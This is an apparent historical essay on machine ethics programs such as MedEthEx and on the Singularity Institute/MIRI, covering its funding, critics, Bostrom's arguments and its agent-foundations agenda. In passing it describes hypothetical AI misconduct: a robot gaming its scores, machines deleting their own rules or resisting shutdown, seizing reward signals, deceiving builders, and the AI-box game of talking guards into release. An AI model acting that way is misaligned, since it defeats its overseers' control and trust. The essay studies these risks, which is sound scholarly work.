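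Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009) is the field's best-known book. Its subject is what they called "artificial moral agents", and it describes two ways to build them. In a top-down design, the programmer chooses a moral theory or a set of rules and the machine applies it. In a bottom-up design, the machine acquires its standards through learning or simulated evolution. Wallach and Allen expected engineers to need a mixture of both.

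*Moral Machines* (2009) drew its examples from existing systems, such as the software that shut down power plants during the American blackout of 2003 and left people almost no time to intervene. Its reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought that putting power networks and service robots in one category distorted the field. By contrast, the blogger Bayesian Investor, who reviewed the book in 2009, called it a mostly accurate survey but complacent about superhuman AI.

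### How a program learned from four patients

The Andersons' first program, JEREMY, applied Jeremy Bentham's view that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure after subtracting the displeasure. The user estimated how much each action would please or displease each person, from 2 to –2, and how likely this was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplied the two numbers for each person and added up the results. An action that was very likely to please one person a lot and somewhat likely to displease another a little scored (2 × 0.8) – (1 × 0.5) = 1.1.

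The arithmetic was easy, but most ethicists reject the theory because it could justify killing one person to save five. The Andersons turned to W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who held that we have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that any of them can give way to a stronger one. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger. Susan Anderson wanted a better answer and hoped computers could help find one, which was a major reason for her interest in machine ethics, according to Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*. So part of her motivation was a problem in moral philosophy unrelated to controlling powerful machines.

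In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) tried to solve a small version of this problem with a program called MedEthEx. They built it for cases where a competent adult patient has refused a treatment and the health worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

The relevant duties are preventing harm, improving the patient's life, and respecting the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scored both actions on each duty, from –2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The program used the differences between the two actions' scores. The table gives the score for trying again minus the score for accepting, so a positive number favours trying again.

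| What the patient refuses, and why | Harm (H) | Benefit (B) | Autonomy (A) | Ethicist's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +4 | +4 | –3 | Accept |
| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0 | +2 | –2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give a few more months of life, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +2 | +2 | –2 | Try again |
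| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, because of what the doctor believes is depression | 0 | +4 | –2 | Try again |

The autonomy score is –3 when the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and –2 when ignorance, pressure, pain or something similar has interfered with it. The man who refuses the antibiotic will probably die, but he understands this and is acting on settled beliefs, so the health worker has to respect his choice.

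The researchers gave MedEthEx these four cases as correct examples. They made four incorrect examples by swapping the two actions. The program then used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for general rules that cover every correct example and no incorrect one. The rules it found recommend trying again when

A ≥ –2, and either H ≥ 1 or B ≥ 3.

Under the program's rule, the health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Suppose a patient in severe pain refuses an operation that would prevent serious harm but would not otherwise improve his life. His scores are H = 4, B = 0 and A = –2, so the program recommends challenging his refusal, although none of its four examples had this combination.

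In this dilemma, H and B can each take three values and A can take two, which makes eighteen possible cases. MedEthEx learned rules from four of them, and those rules also gave the answers the researchers considered correct in the other fourteen. The result is neat but small. The final rule was short enough to fit on an index card, and the project's own ethicist helped decide which answers were correct.

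MedEthEx had sensible limits for a medical adviser. It could not examine a patient or tell whether he was depressed, so a health worker had to make those judgements and enter the results. It also did not cover fairness between patients, forcing treatment on someone, or a third option such as calling in the patient's family. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that the system could learn a principle only where ethicists agreed on the cases, and they wanted an adviser to hand disputed cases back to the human user.

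### A lasting program on limited machines

Machine ethics passes most of the five tests. It had a problem that others could work on, namely how a machine should choose when its duties conflict. Another team could also copy the Andersons' method, which was to collect cases on which ethicists agree, let a program learn a principle from them, test the principle on new cases, and revise it when it failed. Universities employed the researchers, though few of them worked only on machine ethics.

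The work also lasted. After MedEthEx, the Andersons used the same approach to decide when a machine should remind an elderly patient to take medicine and when it should alert a doctor, and in 2010 they put the result into a small robot. They were still defending the project in 2021, seventeen years after their first paper on it.

The field does less well at building on earlier results. The Andersons extended their own work, but other researchers proposed machines based on Kant, the Golden Rule, neural networks, or simulated evolution that would select the "most moral" programs. They did not converge on one approach, and many never built anything.

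The claim that machine ethics produced no lasting research program is therefore too broad. The field produced one on the moral decisions of limited machines, but none on keeping very capable machines safe.

### Why the methods did not carry over

MedEthEx was safe mainly because of how people used it. A health worker gave it two actions to compare, so it could not propose a third, and it had no goal of its own. If it made a mistake, the ethicist could add a case and retrain it.

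By contrast, a hospital robot that chooses and scores its own actions, and tries to keep its scores high, might learn to frighten patients before the doctor arrives so that nobody refuses treatment. The dilemma would never come up, and the robot would never record a violation of autonomy. Better rules for handling refusals would not fix this, because the robot would be meeting its goal in a way the designers did not intend.

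Three visiting fellows at the Singularity Institute made a more general version of this point. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, identified four assumptions in the machine ethics of the time:

- Humans design the machine, and it cannot redesign itself.
- Humans are more powerful than the machine, so they can give it reasons to cooperate.
- Engineers can test the machine in conditions close to those in which it will work.
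- Engineers improve the machine in small steps, with plenty of time to supervise it.

A superintelligence might break all four. If it can rewrite itself, its designers have to give it goals it will not want to change. If it can overpower people, it has to want good outcomes for their own sake, since nobody can punish it. Testing also becomes less reliable, because motives that lead to harmless behaviour in a weak machine might be catastrophic once it has more knowledge and options.

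Shulman and colleagues thought such a machine would need explicit values that fully reflect human ones, and they urged machine ethicists to study the problem. In a companion paper, *Which consequentialism?* (2009), they warned that even philosophers who judge actions only by their consequences leave many details open and have conflicting intuitions about them, while a programmer would have to settle every one.

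The Andersons had considered the fear that a machine might behave well at first and later begin to favour itself. They thought it came from experience with people. They argued that evolution may have made humans selfish, but that engineers can build machines without that tendency.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that removing selfishness might not be enough. A machine that is very good at achieving its goals will treat any rule that blocks them as an obstacle. It might delete the rule from its own code or build another machine without it, even if it does not care about itself. This is the most important disagreement between the two groups, and the Institute's authors had the better argument about machines that pursue goals on their own. The objection does not apply to the Andersons' advisers, which did not pursue goals.

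Muehlhauser and Helm also considered making the moral theory the machine's goal. They asked the reader to imagine an all-powerful genie that will enforce whatever moral principles it is given, literally and forever. A genie told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience, and one told to minimise suffering might painlessly kill everyone. Rules such as "do not harm humans" also fail, because someone has to define "harm" and "humans" precisely.

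In 1982 Good suggested that a machine could read many examples of ethical behaviour and work out a general theory from them, which might seem to avoid the need for definitions. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that the machine might learn the wrong lesson. They repeated a story about an army that trained a neural network to recognise tanks in a forest. The photographs with tanks came from a sunny day and the others from a cloudy one, so the network learned to tell sun from cloud. The story may be a legend, but engineers have since found the same fault in real image classifiers.

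They did not analyse the Andersons' system, MedEthEx, in detail, and they mentioned duties like Ross's only among the many theories they had no space to examine. But their objection does apply to MedEthEx. Its learning method extends each rule to nearby cases as long as there is no known counterexample among them, and the researchers counted these guesses as safe "until we receive evidence to the contrary". With eighteen cases, an ethicist can check every guess. A superintelligence would face situations that nobody had listed, and a disaster might be the first evidence that a guess was wrong.

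### Should a machine have morals at all?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and former visiting fellow at the Institute, rejected both the aim and the methods of machine ethics. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), he complained that most papers in the field only argued about which moral code to install. He thought no code could satisfy everyone because people disagree about ethics. He added that a machine that behaved as well as a human would still sometimes behave immorally. He wanted machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding" instead.

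He proposed instead to treat AI safety as a branch of engineering. One project was to turn confinement, which Vinge had doubted would work, into a computer security problem. The AI's keepers would ask only questions that people could eventually answer themselves. For example, a scientist with two equally promising cancer treatments, each needing three years of work, could ask which to try first. The AI would answer with a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and the answer could only save time. He also set the harder challenge of building a self-improving system that can prove each new version of itself safe.

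In an interview, Muehlhauser told Yampolskiy that he thought safety engineering might be enough for limited systems, but that a fully autonomous machine with general intelligence would need goals that match what people want. On this point Muehlhauser, who headed the Institute, was closer to the machine ethicists than to Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy replied that fully autonomous machines can never be safe and that nobody should build them. He did not expect to persuade the world, and he admitted that he saw no permanent solution.

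Yampolskiy's position was not entirely consistent. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which he wrote with Joshua Fox of the Institute, also rejected machine ethics, but it challenged researchers to develop systems with "human-friendly values" and criticised attempts to make AI safe by constraining its behaviour. That is close to what Muehlhauser wanted and different from confinement. The Institute's authors and allies agreed that machine ethics was inadequate for superintelligence, but not on what should replace it.

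### What the machine ethicists answered

Wallach and Allen replied to the complaint that their book had neglected the Institute's work on Friendly AI. A LessWrong post, *Allen & Wallach on Friendly AI*, quotes their reply at length. They described two communities that disagreed about how soon superhuman machines would arrive. They agreed that a method for keeping an advanced AI's goals stable would be valuable for moral machines too, but asked whether anyone would develop one and what other advances would have to come first. They encouraged the two communities to collaborate. The person who posted the reply wrote that there was "Not much to this".

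In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) was more openly sceptical and doubted that a singularity would happen. He noted that people who expect one often assume that intelligence is basically computation. He thought friendly AI would need considerable scientific progress in several areas.

This was a reasonable position in 2011, when nobody could study a machine like the one the Institute feared. *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis, made the similar point that the Friendly AI writers were still far from building a working moral machine. The Andersons, by contrast, had programs that ran. But scepticism about timing is a weaker reason to wait if the research may take decades. Shulman and colleagues had argued that safety might become urgent suddenly, so researchers should start before they know when they will need the results.

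One commenter under the LessWrong post sided with Wallach and Allen and proposed first building an AI of less than human intelligence, so that researchers could see what they were dealing with. Another replied that some of the lessons might not apply to a smarter system, and that a machine cleverer than its builders realised could deliberately mislead them. Both had a point, since AI developers have learned a great deal from weaker systems but still do not know which lessons will hold for much stronger ones.

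The Andersons later gave a more practical reason for leaving superintelligence alone. In *Towards Moral Machines*, a 2021 discussion, Michael Anderson recalled that people had dismissed machine ethics itself as science fiction. He and his wife had therefore "purposefully limited the scope" of their research to immediate concerns, hoping to convince others that the work was necessary. Talking about superintelligence would have made that harder. He said this long afterward, but it fits what they chose to build.

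He acknowledged the danger. If superintelligence became real and people had given little thought to how it should treat them, he said, they would probably have little say in how it did. Susan Anderson disagreed with the Institute about something else. Bostrom and Yudkowsky asked how to load human values into a machine, but she did not want to load all of them, because humans often behave badly. She thought engineers should aim for something better, which makes the problem harder because someone has to decide which values to leave out.

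### Machine ethics and language models

The people who decide how language models should behave now face many of the questions machine ethicists asked, and some have borrowed directly from the field. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks, who later co-founded the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues released ETHICS, a large collection of moral test questions for language models. They presented it as progress on machine ethics and a step towards AI that shares human values. In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model trained on about 1.7 million moral judgements. Its designers drew on the philosopher John Rawls, whose method of moving back and forth between particular cases and general principles had also inspired the Andersons.

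The main methods for training language models came from outside machine ethics. RLHF, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its outputs, grew out of research on reinforcement learning. Like MedEthEx, it generalises from human verdicts on particular cases. But MedEthEx produced a principle that an ethicist could read and dispute, whereas RLHF adjusts a very large number of numerical settings that nobody can read that way. The Andersons would have had trouble accepting the result as what Moor called an explicit ethical agent.

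They raised this worry themselves in 2021. They could not see how anyone would guarantee ethical behaviour from systems that learn from unvetted data in ways people cannot inspect. They thought the public was unlikely to accept such systems without a guarantee, although the public went on to do so.

Some developers have also tried written principles. In Anthropic's "constitutional" training, from 2022, a model criticised and revised its own answers according to a list of principles. This combines a top-down list with learning, much as Wallach and Allen expected, though the similarity alone does not show that Anthropic got the idea from them.

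Machine ethics has a small place in recent accounts of AI safety and ethics. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in these areas, and only ten described their main area as normative, the category closest to moral philosophy. Participants were recruited mainly through one conference, so that proportion may not hold across the field. Like Roytburg and Miller, Bo and colleagues trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They trace AI ethics to older studies of how algorithms affect society, and do not credit the machine ethicists with either.

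## How did the Singularity Institute keep going?

Donors funded the Singularity Institute through a decade in which it dropped its first plan, cancelled its first software project and published little research. Its original aim was to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible. The donors seem to have been supporting Yudkowsky and his cause more than any particular piece of work, so he could change his mind about that aim without losing his income.

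### A superintelligence by 2010

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described how a small organisation could bring about Good's intelligence explosion by creating a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself and use each improvement to make the next. Yudkowsky wanted to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He expected a superintelligence to prevent that, so he considered it dangerous to delay AI. He wanted supporters to oppose AI regulation, or to evade it if that failed, and he thought the project might have to move to Australia or even China. Joy, writing a few months later, also feared nanotechnology but drew the opposite conclusion.

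The plan relied on volunteers and companies. Programmers would get free AI software that helped them find errors in their code, an industry would grow around it, and the industry would help develop the AI. Soon after the Institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky dropped this plan. He now thought a private team could design the seed AI with fewer resources.

In July 2001 the Institute began work on Flare, a programming language meant to help build an AI. It cancelled the project in 2003. Yudkowsky also wrote several long documents on how to design a self-improving AI, but nobody built one. In its first three years, the Institute did not build the AI it had promised or develop much of a program for keeping such an AI safe.

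### When did the danger become the main concern?

In 1997 Yudkowsky believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, because it would understand morality better than people do. If that were true, nobody would need to design a safe one.

In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), Yudkowsky dates his first doubt to 2000. He realized that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning and nothing was right or wrong. He took this seriously because Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute, would presumably prefer to live, and Yudkowsky felt he owed Atkins a project that respected that wish. He began to work out how a programmer could write a fallback morality into a machine, which he then regarded as a small repair to a sound plan.

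A science-fiction story changed his mind more thoroughly. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he had invented a device for the story that forced the future towards certain outcomes without being intelligent. He compared it with human intelligence and natural selection, and decided that all three were "optimization processes", which push the world into a narrow range of possible futures. Such a process doesn't inherently lead to a good outcome, and a powerful machine could steer the world towards any goal its designers gave it, including a pointless one. He concluded that his 1997 design would have exterminated humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

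Yudkowsky dates this realisation to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), where he writes that he knew he had to stop and admit he was not ready to build an AI. He was writing from memory six years later, and admits he is unsure of the order of events, or even the years. A commenter who remembered the period thought most of it had happened about a year earlier. MIRI gives 2000 to 2003 for both his realisation and the change in its research. Late 2002 is the best single date for his decision, give or take a year.

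The Institute changed more slowly than its founder. Until 2006 its tax forms kept the founding mission of creating a Friendly AI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2007 the Institute appointed the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as director of research, and a year later it helped to found OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general AI. In 2011 Yudkowsky still hoped to finish his theory, write the program and run it. Even the 2013 mission statement allowed for the Institute to build a superintelligence itself "as necessary".

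Around 2002, the Institute switched from trying to build an AI quickly to first learning how to build one safely. Only much later did it give up on building one. The Institute, now MIRI, calls for a halt to AI development until somebody has solved the alignment problem, which is close to the relinquishment Joy proposed.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected to the new strategy in a comment on the 2008 essay. He thought that anyone who tried to solve the safety problem without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and that somebody less careful would finish first. Another reader replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Both points are reasonable, but Legg's first objection is harder to answer, because a theory of safety may not fit the kind of AI people end up building.

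### The founder and the donors

Yudkowsky was twenty when he helped found the Institute. He hadn't attended high school or university, so he had no academic post to protect and no obvious profession to return to. Joy and Rees had many other things to do after their warnings, but Yudkowsky had already written that he intended to spend his life on the Singularity.

His position also made it easier to stop building AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he complains that people who want to create general AI respect those who are writing code, or at least say they are ready to, and that anyone who admits not knowing how to do it loses status at once. A company that had promised investors a return in five years could hardly have made that admission, but the Institute's donors were not expecting their money back.

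Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, provided the Institute's start-up money. The Institute began to accept donations in April 2001, after gaining tax-exempt status. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of its Wikipedia entry, describes the early supporters as transhumanists and futurists who mostly dealt with the Institute over the internet. In his plan, Yudkowsky correctly predicted that Silicon Valley millionaires would be its main source of money in the long run.

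Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched up to $100,000 in donations in a fundraising drive that ended in February 2006. He joined the Institute's advisory board that month. Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000 in a similar drive five years later. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* still lists Tallinn, Evans and the Thiel Foundation among its major donors.

Even with every dollar matched, the two drives could raise only $200,000 and $250,000, enough to employ a few people in California for a year. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, more than Thiel's contribution to the first drive. The Institute recovered part of the money through the courts and soon promoted Labenz to chief compliance officer. By 2014 its finances were more secure. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary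 of that year's tax filing, compares it with non-profits in the $1 million to $5 million range and shows a surplus of 16 percent.

The staff was small too. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the Institute needed an executive director and good programmers. It found its director, Tyler Emerson, almost a year later. About a month after that, Michael Anissimov, a volunteer, became advocacy director, and he was later media director. In February 2005 the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, closer to the kind of donor it needed. Summer interns arrived in 2008 and visiting fellows in 2009, but Yudkowsky was the only researcher who had been there from the start.

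### Summits, essays and recruits

In 2006 the Institute helped organise the first Singularity Summit, a one-day conference at Stanford on whether machines might surpass human intelligence and what would follow. The Summit took place every year until 2012. Speakers also discussed robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine, so much of the programme had little to do with making AI safe. But the Summit brought the Institute into contact with rich and well-known people who were unlikely to read a technical paper on goal systems. Legg and his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, for example, used the 2010 Summit to approach Thiel.

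Yudkowsky's essays were probably a better way to find researchers. In the same 2003 message, he had mentioned a book on rationality that would attract talented people. He later explained that after years of failing to interest others in his problem, he had decided they first needed to understand more basic things, such as why people give no more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000. From 2006 he wrote about these subjects on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started. He finished the main series in April 2009, two months after launching his own forum, LessWrong.

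The essays taught probability, common errors of reasoning and Yudkowsky's view of the mind, and seldom required readers to accept the Institute's conclusions at the outset. A reader who had agreed with several hundred pages of this was well prepared for his argument about AI. Many of the visiting fellows had first encountered the Institute through LessWrong. Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* novel, in which Harry is a young scientist, also brought in donors. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that at least four of the major donors in 2013 had first come across the Institute through the novel.

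Recruits who had learned to reason from the same essays were likely to share the author's blind spots, and many academics never read the essays because they were blog posts. Still, the essays turned admirers into colleagues, and Joy had no comparable way to do that.

### What could a newcomer extend?

Three of Yudkowsky's early writings dealt with how to make a superintelligence safe. The first, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), was a book-length description of a mind that would want to benefit people and would keep wanting to as it improved itself. Burden et al. explain that the mind's main goal would be to become friendlier. It would start with a rough idea of friendliness and correct it from experience, much as a scientist corrects a theory.

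Yudkowsky meant this design to solve a real difficulty. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change that goal, because the change would make the original goal harder to achieve. It would have a reason to listen to them if it instead treated its current goal as a guess that might be mistaken. But Yudkowsky described the design mostly in prose, using his own vocabulary, which gave other researchers little they could test or prove. Within two years he had also rejected much of the thinking behind it.

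In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a machine should do what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we would like to be. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Following his instructions would get him an empty box, so the machine should give him box B, which he would ask for if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to do this for everyone at once and to act only where the improved wishes agree.

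This would mean that programmers don't have to choose a moral theory, a problem that had troubled the machine ethicists. It also partly addresses Susan Anderson's worry about copying human faults, because people often wish they had fewer faults. Burden et al. call it a design philosophy rather than a blueprint, and ask how much agreement the machine would need before it could act. Yudkowsky also did not show how a machine could calculate what everyone alive would want if they were better informed.

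His chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) was the most useful of the three for an outsider. He distinguished philosophical failure, in which the designers choose the wrong goal and the machine achieves it, from technical failure, in which they choose a good goal but the machine learns a different one. The network in the tank story was a technical failure, because it learned to recognise sunny days instead of tanks.

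One of Yudkowsky's examples came from a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard that machines could learn to value human happiness from people's faces and voices. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence trained on pictures of smiling people might fill the galaxy with molecular smiling faces. Hibbard read a draft and replied that the comparison with the tanks did not apply to reinforcement learning in general, and that he had already replaced the 2001 proposal with a better one. The two were arguing about a specific design, and someone else could have taken the argument further.

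Yudkowsky also tested Vinge's question of whether people could keep a superintelligence locked up. In 2002 he played a confined AI in a typed conversation, while another person played its guard. He persuaded the first two guards to release him, and in 2005 he persuaded Carl Shulman, who later helped write the Institute's critique of machine ethics. If a person can talk his way out, a superintelligence presumably can too. But by his own account Yudkowsky lost two later games, and five games are a very small sample. Because he kept the conversations secret, nobody could study why he won or lost.

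### Karnofsky's critique

The most influential outside review of the Institute came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good with a donation. In February 2011 he questioned the staff about their plans. One was to assemble panels of experts on widely misunderstood topics, and he could not see how that would reduce the danger from AI. He then corresponded with Tallinn about the Institute's work. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined their first call.

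In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong, the Institute's own forum. One of his two main criticisms of its ideas was that a superintelligence built to maximise any goal would be extremely dangerous, even if brilliant people had tried to prove the goal safe, because their theory might contain a mistake. He doubted that the Institute's research would make such a machine safe enough to switch on.

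Karnofsky also accused the Institute of overlooking a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool, as opposed to an agent that acts on its conclusions. Google Maps, for example, calculates a good route and shows it to the driver, but it does not drive the car. He argued that if developers could build very capable tools, people could examine the advice before following it and might never need a Friendly agent.

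He was just as critical of the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, and it seldom did anything that would show whether its ideas worked. He thought the staff were too confident that they reasoned better than other people, considering how little they had achieved. He concluded that GiveWell should not recommend the Institute.

Muehlhauser, who had risen from intern to executive director within a year, accepted much of the criticism of the organisation. He replied that most of it applied to the past and listed what he had improved since taking over.

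Yudkowsky replied to the argument about tools that Google Maps is safe because a driver can tell whether a route is sensible, and because "the fastest way home" is easy to define. A superintelligent tool asked for a plan to cure cancer would have to search and rank an enormous number of possible plans, and a good ranking would have to account for which side effects people would mind. If the best plan were too complicated for anyone to check, the user would have to trust the ranking. The tool's designers would therefore still have to solve the problem of giving it the right values.

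This is a good reply for the most powerful systems, but Karnofsky was right that researchers could learn a lot from useful systems that do not act on their own. He underestimated how soon developers would turn such systems into agents. Companies first sold language models mainly to answer questions, then enabled them to browse websites, run programs and carry out long tasks.

After the critique, the Institute began to look more like a research organisation. In November 2012 it held its first workshop on the mathematics of reasoning machines, and in December it announced the sale of the Singularity Summit. In January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky probably hastened these changes but did not start them. Before his essay appeared, Muehlhauser had been arguing for a narrower focus on research, and the Institute had announced that it would move its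 rationality training to a separate organisation.

Karnofsky later changed his mind about funding the Institute. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he went on to lead, gave it $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017.

### The Institute on the five tests

| | 2005 | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A problem others can work on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A method or list of open questions | Barely | Partly | Yes |
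| Paid people | A few | Yes | Yes |
| Results that build on one another | No | A little | On a small scale |
| Ten years' work | No | Only from the founding | Yes |

In 2005 the Institute did only slightly better than Joy. It could state the problem of how to give a self-improving machine goals that would remain good for people, and it paid a few staff. But its methods were sketches by one man, who had recently disowned his earlier ones. The machine ethicists held their symposium that year and would soon have a program that other people could copy. An observer would have had more reason to expect lasting research from them.

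The Institute had improved by 2010, ten years after its founding but only about eight years after Yudkowsky stopped trying to build an AI. Shulman and his colleagues had written papers that extended Yudkowsky's arguments, and LessWrong readers were working on Yudkowsky's ideas about how a rational machine should make decisions. The clearest change by 2014 was that the Institute had a technical agenda, a written list of open mathematical problems.

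### How much did Bostrom owe to Yudkowsky?

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with support from James Martin, a wealthy writer on computing, so it did not need the Singularity Institute to get started. Its researchers could study AI alongside other threats to humanity while holding ordinary university posts. Oxford closed the institute in 2024.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) rests on two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine's only goal might be to make paperclips. The second, which builds on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, is that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, such as more resources and their own survival. The paperclip maker would resist being switched off because it could no longer make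 paperclips. Together, these claims mean that a superintelligence could be dangerous even if nobody had designed it to be hostile.

He also gave a simple formula for how fast a machine might improve:

rate of improvement = effort put into improving it ÷ difficulty of improving it.

At first, people supply most of the effort. Once the machine can do most of the research, each gain in its intelligence adds to the effort, and progress could become very fast unless further gains become harder just as quickly.

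Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reported two objections to this part of Bostrom's book. Hanson argued that innovation is spread across many people and projects, so a single project was unlikely to outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that putting more money into a technology reliably makes it improve faster. Brundage thought Bostrom had not settled the matter and had offered few concrete suggestions for governments and companies.

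Still, Brundage considered it by far the best work on the subject. Most earlier discussion had appeared in conference papers, mixed collections and journalism, and he found Bostrom clearer and more rigorous. Elon Musk, who had praised the book, soon gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, and $1.5 million of it went to a centre led by Bostrom. That $1.5 million was twelve times what Tallinn and Evans had offered to match four years earlier.

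Bostrom did not learn from Yudkowsky that superintelligence was possible or important. He was writing about it in the late 1990s, when Yudkowsky still thought that any superintelligence would be good. His 2002 paper on existential risks included the possibility that people might give a superintelligence the wrong goals by mistake. By then Yudkowsky had published *Creating Friendly AI* but had not yet decided to stop trying to build a superintelligence. The two men belonged to the same transhumanist circles and had both read Good and Vinge, so it is hard to say who influenced whom on the basic danger.

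Yudkowsky's influence on Bostrom is clearer on the question of what to do about AI risk. *Superintelligence* discusses Yudkowsky's idea of Coherent Extrapolated Volition at length as a way to choose a machine's values. Bostrom also follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. The two wrote a paper together on the ethics of AI, and Bostrom was one of the Institute's advisers.

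Yudkowsky benefited as well. Bostrom's institute sponsored *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky published most of the essays that brought in his recruits, and Bostrom co-edited the volume that contained Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. Without Yudkowsky, Bostrom would probably still have warned academics about superintelligence, but he would have had less to say about how to make it safe.

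## What was the Institute's technical agenda, and what came of it?

In December 2014, fourteen years after its founding, MIRI published a list of mathematical problems for other researchers to work on. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), by MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, argued that solving these problems would make it easier to build a safe superintelligence later. MIRI made progress on some of them but did not completely solve any of the main ones. From 2017 it put more effort into a different, secret line of research, and by 2024 it had turned to policy and public argument.

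### Theory before the machine

Soares and Fallenstein asked how to build an agent (a system that chooses actions to achieve goals) that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it. They also asked how to specify good goals, and how to make the agent help its programmers correct their mistakes.

The Institute's researchers did not think testing would be enough. They cited a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio and picked up the signal from nearby computers. It could not have found this trick in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant. A superintelligence might find far stranger shortcuts that its designers would not have tested for.

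Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a theory first, and used chess to explain what they meant. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could play by searching a branching tree of moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can understand a practical chess program as an approximation of that search. Nobody had an equally clear description of what an intelligent agent in the real world should be approximating.

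AI developers went ahead without the theory the agenda sought. Soares and Fallenstein had warned that rules of thumb might produce superhuman systems that "work for reasons we don't quite understand". Deep learning developed much this way, though its systems were not yet superhuman in general.

In a revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein gave four reasons for choosing these problems. Researchers could start on them at once, few people were already working on them, the answers would help with alignment in particular, and nobody could safely leave the problems to an AI. A capable AI might improve computer vision for its owners, but one with a reason to deceive people would be a poor choice to work on preventing deception.

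Some of the problems were older than the agenda. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way for a machine to predict its observations, and Marcus Hutter later extended this to a machine that also acts. Hutter and Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who had criticised Yudkowsky's strategy in 2008, turned the idea into a measure of intelligence that scores a machine by the rewards it observes. Soares and Fallenstein objected that a machine could score well by seizing control of the reward signal.

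They wanted to score what happens in the world instead, which is hard because a machine's way of describing the world can change. Suppose a machine is meant to make as much diamond as possible, and its programmers have defined diamond as an arrangement of atoms. If the machine starts describing the world in terms of quantum physics, it has to work out what counts as an atom in the new description. Without a method for this, a change in its understanding of physics could change what it tries to make.

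### How can an AI trust its successor?

A seed AI of the kind Yudkowsky had planned would have to judge whether its improved successor was safe. It could not do this by predicting everything the successor would do, because a successor it could fully predict would be no smarter than it was.

Suppose the first AI may act only when it has proved that an action is safe, and it gives its successor the same rule. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the first AI must establish that whatever the successor proves is true. This is a problem because, if the two machines use the same system of mathematics, the first has to prove that its own system never proves anything false.

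Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, makes this impossible for any consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Write □P for "the system can prove P". The theorem is:

if the system proves □P → P, then the system proves P.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. An AI that trusted all its own proofs would accept "if I can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". It could therefore prove that 0 = 1, and from that anything else, so its proofs of safety would be worthless.

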